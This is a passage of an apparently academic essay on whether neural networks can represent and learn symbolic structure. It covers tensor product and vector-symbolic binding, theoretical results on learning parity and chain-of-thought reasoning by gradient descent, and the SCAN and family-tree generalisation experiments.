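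With these roles, the method stores John in the first column and Mary in the second. Many networks already kept separate groups of units for separate roles, as Hinton's family-tree network did for the person and the relationship. Smolensky treats such schemes as special cases, because his method also works when every number takes part in every role. For example, if the agent role is (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role is (0.8, −0.6), "John hit Mary" becomes [2.6 1.8; 2.2 −0.4], where each entry mixes John and Mary. Multiplying by (0.6, 0.8) still gives exactly John's vector, (3, 1).

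Recovery can be exact as long as no role vector is a combination of the others. Role vectors of two numbers therefore allow only two roles, and adding a third role for the verb would require at least three numbers. If there are more roles than numbers in each role vector, the recovered fillers start to mix, but gradually.

The method can also keep the two couples apart, but it needs more numbers to do so. Adding the matrix for "Bill hit Sally" to the one for "John hit Mary" would recreate the earlier confusion, since asking for the agent would return the sum of John and Bill. The solution is to bind each whole sentence to a further role, such as "first clause" or "second clause". If the clause roles have two numbers each, this doubles each sentence matrix from four numbers to eight. Each further level of nesting multiplies the size again. With fillers of 50 numbers and roles of 10, one level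 takes 500 numbers and six levels take 50 million.

In the 1990s, Tony Plate avoided this growth with holographic reduced representations, which compress each product back to the size of the original vectors. The compression, called circular convolution, adds the entries of Smolensky's matrix along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), two numbers are enough to tell the sentences apart. "John hit Mary" becomes (3 + 2, 1 + 1), or (5, 2), and "Mary hit John" becomes (2, 5).

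Recovery is no longer exact, however. Extracting the agent from (5, 2) gives (5, 2), which is John's vector (3, 1) plus (2, 1), a scrambled version of Mary's vector. The system then has to find the known vector closest in direction. The cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, is 0.998 for John and 0.75 for Mary, so the system correctly chooses John. But "John hit himself" becomes (4, 4), for which the cosine is 0.89 for John and 0.95 for Mary, so the system would wrongly choose Mary as the agent.

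Such errors become rare in longer vectors, because long random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another and their noise mostly cancels out. *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, 2024) describes a related scheme from a family called vector-symbolic architectures, which assign vectors to symbols and carry out symbolic operations as arithmetic on the vectors. To record that George Washington was born in Virginia, the scheme multiplies the Washington and Virginia vectors entry by entry. Dividing the product by the Washington vector gives back Virginia. The scheme can add a second product, for Lyndon Johnson and Texas, to the first. Dividing the sum by the Johnson vector then gives Texas plus noise.

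We can estimate the capacity of such a scheme by assuming that each vector has 1,000 random entries of +1 or −1. We score each candidate answer by multiplying it with the recovered vector, entry by entry, and averaging the results. When ten pairs share one vector, the right answer scores about 1 and each wrong answer about 0, with noise of about 0.1. With a thousand pairs, the noise grows to about 1, as large as the right answer's score.

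### Whether the parts are really there

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) object to Smolensky's construction partly on causal grounds. The written sentence "John hit Mary" contains the word "John", so a machine that reads the sentence can react to that word, but the matrix [2.6 1.8; 2.2 −0.4] does not contain the vector (3, 1). They argue that a part that isn't present can't cause anything, so no process can be sensitive to it.

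Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), points out that they support this with little more than the rhetorical question of how else it could work. The matrices above suggest an answer. Multiplying [3 1; 1 2] on the right by [0 1; 1 0] exchanges its columns and gives [1 3; 2 1], so "John hit Mary" becomes "Mary hit John". The same multiplication exchanges agent and patient for any two people, including people the designer never thought of. It does this without extracting either person from the matrix. A similar matrix exchanges the spread-out roles. The multiplication applies a rule with variables, "turn *x hit y* into *y hit x*", and is also a continuous function with a useful slope.

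Fodor and McLaughlin's other objection is that a network's designer doesn't have to use tensor products. In a passage quoted by Guarini (1996) in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, they grant that Smolensky could wire a network to represent "aRb" if and only if it can represent "bRa", but say he could just as well wire it to represent "aRb" if and only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. On their view, a symbol system guarantees systematicity, while a connectionist network only permits it.

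Guarini replies that "connectionist architecture" is too loose a term to guarantee anything, but that the more specific tensor product architecture does guarantee systematicity. Given vectors for the fillers and the roles, the network can form every combination. This reply is fair, and the objection also applies to symbols. A programmer could write a symbolic grammar in which "John" can only be a subject, so symbols don't guarantee systematicity without a sensible grammar either. Still, Guarini's answer relies on a designer choosing the right architecture, and LeCun wants as much as possible to be learned instead.

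Smolensky denied that he was merely implementing a symbol system. He thought a network that only implemented a symbolic program might run faster and survive hardware faults, but would be just as brittle as the program. In his view, vectors often have useful symbolic descriptions, but the network should process them by satisfying many soft constraints in parallel, which symbolic rules can only approximate. He compared this to quantum physics, where a discrete set of particle species sits within continuous spaces of states.

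*Neurocompositional computing* (2022), with Smolensky as first author, argues that a system with separate compositional and continuous components would not be enough to model the mind, because in central areas of cognition the same representation has to be both compositional and continuous.

Fodor (1997) replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that Smolensky's solution still didn't work. According to the blog post *Classicism, Connectionistm, and The Harmonic Mind*, Smolensky said the exchange ended with neither side persuaded.

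Aydede argues that both sides had tied the language of thought to a detail of implementation. On his view, a system has a language of thought if it has structured representations and its operations respond to that structure, even if the parts of a representation aren't laid out side by side like words on a page. A successful version of Smolensky's model would therefore be a new kind of language of thought. It would vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn's view of the mind while using the trainable vectors LeCun asked for.

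### Bottou's trainable pairs

In Smolensky's construction, the designer fixes the binding operation in advance. *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning* (Bottou, 2011), which LeCun recommended, proposes learning the operation instead. The paper defines reasoning broadly, as answering a new question by applying algebraic operations to knowledge the system already has. Logical inference counts as reasoning in this sense, and so does reconnecting trained modules for a new purpose.

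Bottou's example is a system that names people in photographs. Labelled photographs of each person are scarce, but it is easy to collect pairs of faces that belong to the same person and pairs that don't. Two faces in one picture usually belong to different people, and two faces in successive frames of a video usually belong to the same person. An engineer can train an image-processing module to tell whether two faces match, then connect it to a new module that supplies names. Bottou regards combining modules in this way as a rudimentary form of reasoning and asks what richer rules for combining them would allow.

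His main proposal for language is an association module, a trainable function that takes two vectors and returns one in the same space, so it can take its own output as an input. It can combine "the" with "mat", then "on" with the result, and continue until five applications have reduced "the cat sat on the mat" to a single vector. Another module scores how meaningful each intermediate vector is, and the system looks for the grouping of words with the highest total score. Training replaces one word at random in a real piece of text and adjusts all the modules by gradient descent so that the real text scores higher than the altered one.

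A dissociation module does the reverse, splitting a vector into the two that went into it. Bottou compares the two modules to three basic operations in the programming language Lisp, where "cons" joins two items into a pair, "car" returns the first item and "cdr" returns the second. Lisp programmers use these operations to build lists and trees of any shape, which are enough to represent any formula of propositional logic. Unlike Lisp's pairs, Bottou's vectors can also be close together or far apart, which helps guide a search.

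Preliminary results were modest. A student project trained the association module on five-word segments of Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The nearest neighbours of "two men" included "three men", "two children" and "two women", and those of "red house" included "french house" and "red court". Bottou also cites an independent system by Richard Socher and colleagues, which placed "decline to comment" close to "would not disclose the terms". That system also grouped the words in sentences about as well as statistical parsers of the 2000s.

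These results show that combined vectors can capture similarity of meaning, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had not disputed. They don't show that a system can recover the parts of "John hit Mary" from its vector, because the neighbour lists tested only association. Bottou suggested training another module to change a sentence's vector to the past tense and then converting the result back into words, but he said that how far such manipulations could go was an entirely open question.

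He did identify numerical precision as a firm limit on how deeply a vector of fixed size can nest pairs, whereas Lisp can nest them as deeply as memory allows. For example, fifty 32-bit numbers hold 1,600 bits. Picking out one word from a vocabulary of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the vector can distinguish sequences of at most 160 words, even with a perfect code that leaves no room for representing similarity.

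Researchers already disagreed in 1988 about whether a limit of this kind matters. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that human linguistic ability is unbounded in principle, and that only memory and attention limit it in practice. They quote the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who pointed out that people can hardly process "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, although it piles one clause on another. Both examples are far shorter than the 160-word limit, so the vector's capacity is probably not the main problem for everyday sentences.

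Bottou is more cautious about full logic. With variables and quantifiers such as "for every x", his modules would provide first-order logic, the system used for the Socrates example. He mentions Smolensky's work as one way to bind variables, but remarks that such methods "cannot avoid the computational complexity of first-order logic problems". Binding lets a reasoner represent a formula, but working out what follows from a set of formulas may still require searching a huge number of combinations. No algorithm can decide for every first-order formula whether it is valid, and this remains true when formulas are represented as vectors. The combinatorial explosion described in claim 2 as an objection to symbols would therefore also affect a vector system that tried to do everything logic can do.

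Bottou responded by setting a more modest goal, the informal reasoning that people do easily. One module might substitute a particular person for every mention of "she" in a sentence. Another might judge whether one statement is a sensible instance of another in context. For example, a cat and a turtle are both pets in a household but belong to different families in biology.

### Concepts as vectors

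Piantadosi and colleagues combine these constructions with findings from psychology. People agree faster that a robin is a bird than that a goose is, and they treat some even numbers as more typical than others, although "even number" has a strict definition. Distances between vectors naturally explain these effects. People also use concepts in definitions, theories and step-by-step procedures, which psychologists had usually modelled with symbols. Piantadosi and colleagues argue that a single vector format could support all these uses, because vector-symbolic architectures can encode trees, graphs, logic and even general-purpose programming languages.

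Piantadosi and colleagues explain how vectors get their meaning by analogy with fractions. Most computer processors have no built-in fractions, but a programmer can represent a/b as the pair of integers (a, b) and define addition by (a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd). The integer a is the numerator only because of how the operations treat it. They suggest that a vector likewise gets its meaning from its relations to other vectors and from what the system does with it. Symbols get their meaning in much the same way, and they present their view as unifying earlier theories, including symbolic ones.

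The language of thought still has defenders. *Systematicity redux* (2009) restates the 1988 dilemma and maintains that connectionists have to answer it. In 2023, Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum argued that research on perception, infants and animals supports the hypothesis. Their marks of a language of thought include discrete constituents and roles that are independent of their fillers. Evidence of such independence in people counts against a vector theory that relies on similarity alone, but not against vectors in general, because tensor products also keep roles and fillers independent.

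Piantadosi and colleagues themselves raise a difficulty that seems more serious. Binding works best when vectors are perpendicular, and designers often get this by choosing them at random. But random vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday would be no more alike than those for Tuesday and Norway, which loses the generalisation that made vectors attractive. If the two weekdays have similar vectors instead, a noisy memory will more easily return one in place of the other. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that each task might use its own transformation of a shared vector, so that concepts could be close together for one purpose and far apart for another. They leave the details to future work.

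### What a construction leaves to learning

Smolensky's matrices show that vectors can hold structure, but not that training would find such a solution, and Smolensky didn't claim that it would. In 1990, he thought learning methods were too weak for networks to discover representations of linguistic structure by themselves. He added that if they ever did, someone would still have to explain how the representations worked. Researchers have since found forms of binding in language models that nobody designed for it, but Piantadosi and colleagues still list it as an open question how gradient methods could help vector-symbolic systems learn new symbolic knowledge.

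A small calculation shows how much can depend on the network's design. Suppose we fix Smolensky's format, with the simple roles, and train a network to swap agent and patient. We give it only one example, with the input "John hit Mary" and the correct output "Mary hit John".

If the network applies the same four weights to each row of the matrix, this example determines all four. Gradient descent finds the matrix [0 1; 1 0], and the network can then exchange the roles of any two people. Suppose instead that the network has sixteen weights, one from each of the four input numbers to each of the four outputs. These weights can still express the correct rule, but one example leaves most of them undetermined. Starting from zero, gradient descent arrives at weights that turn every input into some multiple of "Mary hit John". If we then give the network "Mary hit John", it returns the same sentence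 multiplied by two-thirds, although the right answer is "John hit Mary".

Four suitable examples would correct this network. The other network needed only one because its designer had built in the assumption that how a role is treated doesn't depend on who fills it.

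## What has been proved about learning logical functions by gradient descent

The sixteen-weight network that failed to swap agent and patient only needed more examples. For some other functions, gradient descent does not find the right weights in any reasonable time, even though a small network can represent the function exactly. The best-studied of these is parity.

### Parity functions

Suppose someone secretly chooses some of d input bits. The parity function for that choice outputs 1 if an even number of the chosen bits are 1, and −1 otherwise. A learner sees random inputs with their outputs and has to predict the outputs for new inputs. Each bit is either chosen or not, so there are 2^d possible functions.

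Representing any one of them is easy. Let s be the number of chosen bits that are 1. For a subset of three bits, the formula

1 − 2s + 4 max(s − 1, 0) − 4 max(s − 2, 0)

gives 1, −1, 1 and −1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each "max" is a ReLU, a standard unit in modern networks, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A larger subset just needs more units. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, state the general result, which is that k + 1 ReLU units in one hidden layer can compute the parity of any k bits. Claim 3 therefore holds for parity, since a continuous function does the work of the logical one. Claim 4 requires gradient descent to find such a function.

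What makes this difficult is that different parity functions are uncorrelated. Here are two of them on three bits:

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of bits 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity of bits 2 and 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Product | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If parity is written as +1 for even and −1 for odd, multiplying the parity of bits 1 and 2 by the parity of bits 2 and 3 cancels bit 2 and leaves the parity of bits 1 and 3. Any two different subsets leave at least one bit in this way, and the parity of one or more random bits is even half the time. The product therefore averages zero, which means the two parities agree on exactly half the inputs. As a result, a learner that has found 14 of 15 relevant bits predicts no better than one that has found none.

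### A gradient that hardly depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a theorem about gradients. Let p be the network's output, h the target function and ½(p − h)² the error. For a given weight, let g be the slope of the output p. The slope of the average error is then

average of (p × g) − average of (h × g).

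The first average doesn't depend on the target, so all the information about the target is in the second, which measures the correlation between h and g. A single function of the input, such as g, can't correlate strongly with many functions that are uncorrelated with one another, because the squares of its correlations with all of them add up to at most the average of g².

For example, suppose g equals the first of three bits, so the average of g² is 1/2. Its correlation is −1/2 with the parity of bit 1, 1/2 with the parity of the empty subset (which is always 1), and zero with the other six parities. The squares of these correlations add up to 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, which equals the average of g².

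If the target is a random member of a set H of uncorrelated functions, the average squared correlation is at most the average of g² divided by the size of H. Adding this up over all the weights gives the theorem:

variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/|H|,

where G² is a bound on the average squared length of the vector of output slopes. For parities, |H| is 2^d. The bound applies to every architecture, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't remove the problem.

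With 30 bits, 2^d is about a billion, so the choice of target typically changes the gradient by no more than G/33,000. With 48 bits the limit is about G/17,000,000, which is close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. Estimating the gradient from a random sample of m examples adds noise of up to about G/√m, so detecting the target in a single averaged gradient could take around 2^d examples, enough for the learner to memorise most of the possible inputs.

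Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, more than enough to represent any parity of d bits. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as d grew, and at about 30 bits the network did no better than guessing within a reasonable time. The cause is that the network's slopes are almost the same for every parity, although it has useful slopes for many other tasks. Hard rules present a different problem because their slopes are flat.

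### Algebra does better

Parity is easy for a method that symbolic programmers would recognise. Write v₁ = 1 if bit 1 is in the secret subset and 0 if it isn't, and likewise for the other bits. Each example then gives an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose that the inputs 110 and 011 are odd and 111 is even. The equations are

v₁ + v₂ = 1, v₂ + v₃ = 1, v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives v₃ = 1. Then v₂ = 0 and v₁ = 1, so the secret subset consists of bits 1 and 3. This method is Gaussian elimination, which is taught in school for solving simultaneous equations. It needs about d examples and d³ steps, as Kim and Suzuki (2024) note in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. It is fast because it combines examples, whereas the gradient of an average loss only adds up each example's separate contribution.

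This is a counterexample to the general form of claim 2, that a search through discrete formulas must explode. Algebra finds the right formula among 2^d candidates without trying them all. The slope that a continuous search is supposed to follow, meanwhile, gives almost no guidance. But elimination was designed for this one kind of problem and relies on perfect data. If the third label above were wrong, it would return bit 2 alone, which isn't in the subset.

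### What the theorem assumes

The proofs that training fails assume that the learner receives gradients with some small error, which can be far below machine precision. Without this assumption, a bound on the gradient's variance isn't enough to prove failure, because an exact gradient would still depend slightly on the target. Many of the older proofs also let an adversary choose the error.

The theorem also assumes a randomly chosen target. A designer who knows in advance that the target is the parity of all the bits can build a suitable network, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a recurrent network that solves it. Ordinary networks still fail on this function, which the theorem doesn't explain. Shoshani and Shamir proved that for any fixed parity over a large enough subset, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and random starting weights learns essentially nothing unless the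 number of steps, or some other setting, is exponentially large in the size of the subset. They assume random noise in the updates rather than an adversary, but use a simplified loss function. Their guarantee applies only when the number of bits in the subset is at least 72 times the logarithm of a product that includes the network's width and the number of inputs. This usually means hundreds of bits, while networks in experiments already fail at 30.

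Parities of a few bits are learnable because there are far fewer candidates. With 30 inputs, there are 4,060 subsets of three bits but 155 million subsets of fifteen. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture, proved only under specific assumptions, that certain standard networks need at least about d^(k−1) single-example updates to learn a parity of k bits from d inputs. For 30 inputs, ignoring constants, this lower bound is 900 updates for three bits and about 20 trillion for ten.

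### A starting point that can learn anything

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a result that seems to contradict all this. They showed that stochastic gradient descent, updating the weights after every single example, can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. The network has to start from specially built weights, but these can be built in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) without knowing the target.

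The starting network emulates another learning algorithm, which for parity could be Gaussian elimination, and the training updates feed it the data. Training must use one example at a time, because a single labelled example rules out about half of all parities, but averaging over a large batch obscures this information. Abbe and Sandon prove that gradient descent on sufficiently large batches, with a modest amount of noise, can't learn parities from any starting point. An earlier version of their work, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), reported similar failures for random starting weights and perturbed updates.

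Ordinary training starts from random weights, which don't contain a learning algorithm. Anyone able to build the special starting weights would already have such an algorithm and could run it directly, and Abbe and Sandon say there may be no obvious practical reason to use gradient descent instead. For random weights, they conjecture that both kinds of gradient descent fail on any target that a random network almost never correlates with. Their universality theorem still rules out a general proof that gradient descent can't learn parity. It also bears on claim 4, as an extreme case of success through built-in structure.

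### Training on the steps

A designer can also help by training a network on the correct steps of a solution as well as on its final answer, which is called intermediate supervision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network a set of images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. When they trained it only on the final answer, learning became much slower as the number of images grew, until the network made no progress. Training it on the slope of each line as well was far quicker.

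Kim and Suzuki proved that writing out intermediate steps can help a transformer learn parity. They split the parity of k bits into a tree of pairs. With bits written as 1 and −1, parity is multiplication, so the parity of bits 1, 4, 6 and 7 takes three steps, which compute x₁x₄, x₆x₇ and the product of those two. Their transformer has one layer and writes the steps in order. At each step it takes a weighted average of earlier values, then applies a fixed function that turns the average of two values into their product. This function gives 1 for an average of 1 or −1, and −1 for an average of 0. The network only has to learn which two earlier values to average at each step.

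For each pair of earlier values, the gradient contains a sum over the examples of the correct result times the two values. For the right pair, this product is always 1, so with 10,000 examples the sum is 10,000. For a wrong pair, the product is 1 or −1 at random, and the sum is typically only about 100 in size. One large update is therefore enough to direct the network's attention to the right pair at every step. The theorem requires somewhat more than d² examples and "teacher forcing", in which the network receives the correct earlier steps during training instead of its own attempts.

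The gradient-variance theorem helps explain the difference. If 32 of 64 bits matter, there are about 2 × 10^18 possible subsets, but each step involves one of only a few thousand pairs.

In an experiment of this size, with 100,000 examples, a network trained only on answers never did better than guessing. Training on the steps solved the task with teacher forcing but failed without it, because errors in early steps spoiled the later ones. Kim and Suzuki fixed this with a filter that blocks each level of the tree until the previous level works, and proved that a similar system learns in log₂ k updates, or five for 32 bits.

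These results assume favorable conditions, namely a fixed multiplication function that suits parity perfectly, attention that depends only on position, and correct steps that together reveal the secret subset. The results prove that gradient descent can learn a long logical computation when someone has divided it into short pieces, but they do not prove that it can find the division itself.

### The globality degree

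Parity is an artificial task, so Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, wanted a measure that also covers ordinary deduction, such as inferring "if a then c" from "if a then b" and "if b then c". They define a task's globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that one must examine together to gain non-negligible information about the answer, when one already knows how many times each token occurs in the input. "Non-negligible" means that the information shrinks no faster than a fixed inverse power of the input's length. For the parity of k bits out of n, where k is at most half of n, the globality degree is k, because any k − 1 bits reveal nothing.

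Their main test is the cycle task. Each input lists 2n arrows between 2n points, where an arrow from a to b can stand for "if a then b". The arrows form either one cycle of length 2n or two separate cycles of length n. The task is to decide whether a path connects two given points. These points are n steps apart in the single cycle and in different cycles otherwise. Any n − 1 arrows look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n.

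A transformer with 10 million parameters, trained from scratch on the answers, did not learn the task for n = 7 or above within 100,000 iterations of 512 new examples each. At n = 7 there are only 14 arrows, and a simple program could answer by following seven of them. Models with 25 and 85 million parameters also needed roughly exponentially more training as n grew. Less carefully designed tasks can hide this difficulty. With 24 arrows placed at random among 24 points, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 iterations, apparently by using shortcuts such as the number of arrows at each point.

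Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They proved that it cannot do so in one case where the degree grows, a variant of the cycle task with either one cycle of length 3n or three cycles of length n. The proof assumes random starting weights and gradients averaged over all possible examples, with noise or limited precision.

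*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) still describes the general claim as a conjecture. The parity of all the bits is hard to reconcile with it. The number of 1s determines the parity, so the globality degree is low, and the conjecture implies that transformers should learn the function efficiently. But the paper cites a proof that transformers face a very steep error surface on this function, and the paper's own guarantee for learning it is much weaker without intermediate steps than with them.

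### Scratchpads with and without supervision

A scratchpad lets a transformer write intermediate tokens before its answer. Abbe and colleagues distinguish two ways of training a transformer to use one. With an "agnostic" scratchpad, training scores only the final answer, and the model can write anything before it. With an "educated" scratchpad, training also uses correct intermediate tokens.

They prove that an agnostic scratchpad does not help on the three-cycle variant, under assumptions similar to those of the earlier result. Their second conjecture is that it never helps with tasks of high globality. An educated scratchpad for the cycle task lists the points reached by following the arrows from the starting point. Each step then requires little more than finding the arrow that leaves the current point, and the globality degree drops to 3. For parity, a scratchpad that keeps a running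 product of the relevant bits lowers the degree to 2. They prove both figures, but they show only by experiment that a transformer can learn such steps, which it did easily.

After training on points six steps apart, the model failed on points twelve steps apart, so learning to produce correct steps did not guarantee that it had learned a reusable rule. The researchers then changed the attention so that each new step depended only on the question and the latest state. This "inductive scratchpad" worked at twelve steps, but only because they had built in the assumption that every step applies the same rule.

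### Learning from whole chains or from answers

Some tasks are hard for any algorithm, not just gradient descent, to learn from answers alone. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a fixed rule that is applied repeatedly to the sequence so far, adding one token each time. The last token is the answer, and the tokens added before it form a chain of thought, meaning written-out reasoning steps. In the simplest case, the rule is a single threshold unit that takes the latest d bits as input.

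If the learner is given whole chains, every step is a separate example of what the unit should do, and linear programming can find suitable weights in polynomial time. If it is given only the answers, Joshi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the task, provided that certain learning problems based on cryptography are as hard as researchers believe. By contrast, Gaussian elimination could learn parity from answers alone. Joshi and colleagues also construct a richer rule that can simulate any program within a given limit on length and running time, and that an efficient algorithm can still learn from whole chains.

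Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, study the number of examples needed rather than computing time. They prove that when the learner sees full chains, this number need not increase with the length of the chain, as long as the set of possible rules is simple enough to be learnable for a single step. When the learner sees only the answers, the number can increase at essentially any rate up to linear in the length, depending on the set of rules. These results concern the best possible learner, so they don't guarantee that gradient descent on a neural network does as well.

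### Reinforcement learning

Writing out correct steps requires the kind of labour that LeCun objected to in expert systems. Reinforcement learning can avoid much of it because the model generates its own steps, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely.

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer can learn to reason in written steps when the reward depends only on the final answer. Their task has two separate chains of n points each, and the model must name the last point of the chain that contains a given starting point. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve this in one step for every n, which supports LeCun's complaint that a fixed number of layers limits reasoning. With written steps, a single layer is enough,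 because the model can follow the chain one point at a time.

Whether the model learns to step forward along a chain depends on the training examples. If enough of them start near the end of a chain, it learns this in polynomial time and can then do it on longer chains too. If every example starts far from the end, its behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training. Near the end, a single correct step can earn the reward. An untrained model that starts far away will almost certainly jump between the chains before it reaches an end, so it gives the right answer half the time, and a slightly better first step makes almost no difference to the reward.

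An experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a pretrained language model, showed the same pattern on systems of arithmetic equations. The model reached 52.9% accuracy on problems of difficulty 15 when trained only on those problems, and 96.2% when trained on an even mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15. Training on a mixture that stopped at difficulty 10 still gave 91.6%.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about agnostic scratchpads, in which Abbe and colleagues assume a model that starts from random weights and trains without easy examples. Ran-Milo and colleagues assume a model that already prefers forward steps to backward ones, and their proof covers only a simplified one-layer transformer with exact gradients.

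Demonstrations can provide the initial skill even if they are rare. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on parity examples. A share p of the examples included the steps, and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned to write out the steps with probability p, and when they did, they were correct. Otherwise they guessed and were right half the time. If p was below about a third, models that always chose the most likely next token left out the steps and did no better than chance.

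Rewarding correct answers keeps all the long responses but only half of the short ones, so each round doubles the odds of a long response. If p is 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99, and six rounds raise the share above a third. In an experiment with 50 bits and p = 25%, accuracy was still at chance after about ten million examples of ordinary training, and reinforcement learning then quickly raised it to 100%. The proof covers a simpler model built from linear predictors, with a reward that checks the written steps as well as the answer. In this setting, the model learns a correct method from the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning makes it use that method more often.

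### Removing the steps again

Further training can sometimes teach a network that has learned from written steps to work without them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for parity. Training starts with all the steps in the tree of pairs and then hides them one level at a time, while successive layers of the network learn to do the hidden computations. For 32 relevant bits, this takes five layers and five stages, after which the network answers in a single pass. The proof uses an attention pattern designed to match the levels of the tree.

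*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer whose written steps are removed one by one. In both cases, gradient descent reaches a network that computes parity directly, which it could not feasibly have found by training on answers alone. The network could already represent parity, so the difficulty was in finding the right weights.

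They also trained transformers to keep a running total modulo some number, such as 5, and gradually removed the written totals. As they removed more, accuracy fell on inputs from a different distribution than the training data, apparently because the networks had replaced the step-by-step procedure with shortcuts.

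## Tests of whether trained networks follow rules in new cases

A network that replaces a step-by-step procedure with shortcuts may still answer correctly on familiar inputs and make errors only on unfamiliar ones. In behavioural tests of rule-following, experimenters therefore train a network on some of the cases a rule covers and test it on others. A network that has learned the rule should do about equally well on both. One that relies on resemblance to its training examples should get worse as the new cases become less like them, so the result depends heavily on which cases the experimenters hold back.

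### Four missing facts about two families

In 1986, Hinton trained a network on facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, and held back four facts to test it. The trees have the same shape, and twelve relationships (father, aunt, nephew and so on) give 104 facts about them. The network went through the other 100 facts 1,500 times. Hinton then gave it the first person and the relationship from each held-back fact, and counted an answer as correct if the right output unit rose above 0.5 and all the others stayed below. He ran the experiment twice, with different random starting weights. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other.

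Simple association could not have produced these answers. During training, the first person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one, so a learner that only counted which people appear together would have favored those other answers.

The network did better because it had only six units to represent all 24 people, so it had to learn features that many facts had in common. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the others did not encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as the Italian in the same position. Another unit coded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and another coded the branch of the family. None of the six units coded the person's sex, probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman).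 One of the units for relationships only predicted the sex of the answer.

In all four test cases, the network also slightly activated the matching person in the other family, a sign that it was partly reasoning by analogy between the trees. Distributed representations are meant to allow this kind of generalisation. But the test consisted of only eight answers, all about people and relationships the network had already learned well, and 96% of the facts were available for training. It showed that a network could fill small gaps in a table it had nearly memorised, but not how it would handle someone new. Hinton pointed out that to make sensible guesses about a new person, Jane, the network would need a pattern for her with the right units active, and that a random pattern "will not do".

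### A new verb

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether trained networks follow rules in new cases. They built SCAN, a small command language with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. They then trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, to translate commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. They tried 180 network designs.

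They first split the commands at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. The best design translated 99.8% of the test commands correctly. Even a network trained on only 4% of all commands got about 93% of the rest right. However, a random split leaves few test commands that differ much from the training commands. For example, each half of the test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" appeared 83 times in the training set.

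For the harder test, they trained the networks on every kind of command with "walk", "run" and "look", but on "jump" only by itself. The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". Anyone who knows what "jump" and "run twice" mean can do this, but the best network got 1.2% of the commands right.

The same test with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3%. Unlike jumping, turning left is also part of other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had been trained to produce that action in many contexts.

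The networks' vectors explain the failure with "jump". The vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", with cosines of 0.73 and 0.65, but the nearest neighbour of "jump" had a cosine of only 0.15. So the network did not represent "jump" as similar to the other verbs, which is the problem Hinton had described for Jane. A network can apply what it has learned about one word to another only after it has learned from examples that the two are similar. A rule such as "to do x twice, do x and then do x again" would cover "jump" without any examples of longer commands containing it. When Lake and Baroni added eight such commands to the training set, the network's accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%.

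A third test held back the commands that require the longest action sequences. The networks trained on sequences of up to 22 actions and then had to produce sequences of 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% of the commands right, and 60.2% when the experimenters told it how many actions to produce.

Studies published soon afterwards found much the same. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) confirmed the failures by testing networks on new phrases, such as "jump around right", whose words they had already met in other combinations. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together instead of one after another, generalised better on SCAN, but their errors were not systematic, so they had not fully mastered any of the rules either.

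### Practice at learning new words

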